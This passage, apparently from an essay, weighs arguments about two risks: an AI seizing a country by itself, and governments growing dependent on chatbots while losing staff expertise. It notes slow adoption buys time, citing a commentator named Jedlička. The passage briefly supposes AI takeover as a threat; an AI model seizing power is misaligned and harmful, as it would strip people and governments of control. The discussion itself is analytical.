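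The table splits the first argument in two because the halves don't apply equally to both dangers. The point that intelligence isn't power is the best reason to doubt that an AI could seize a country by itself next year, but it is almost irrelevant to a ministry that forwards every file to a chatbot. Slow adoption counts against both dangers, and it gives the opposition that Jedlička expects more time to organise while governments still need their workers.

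The value of the delay depends on how governments use it. A ministry could train staff to check AI's work during those years, or let its experts retire. Even slow change can be hard to reverse. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, but very few could have gone back to steam afterwards.
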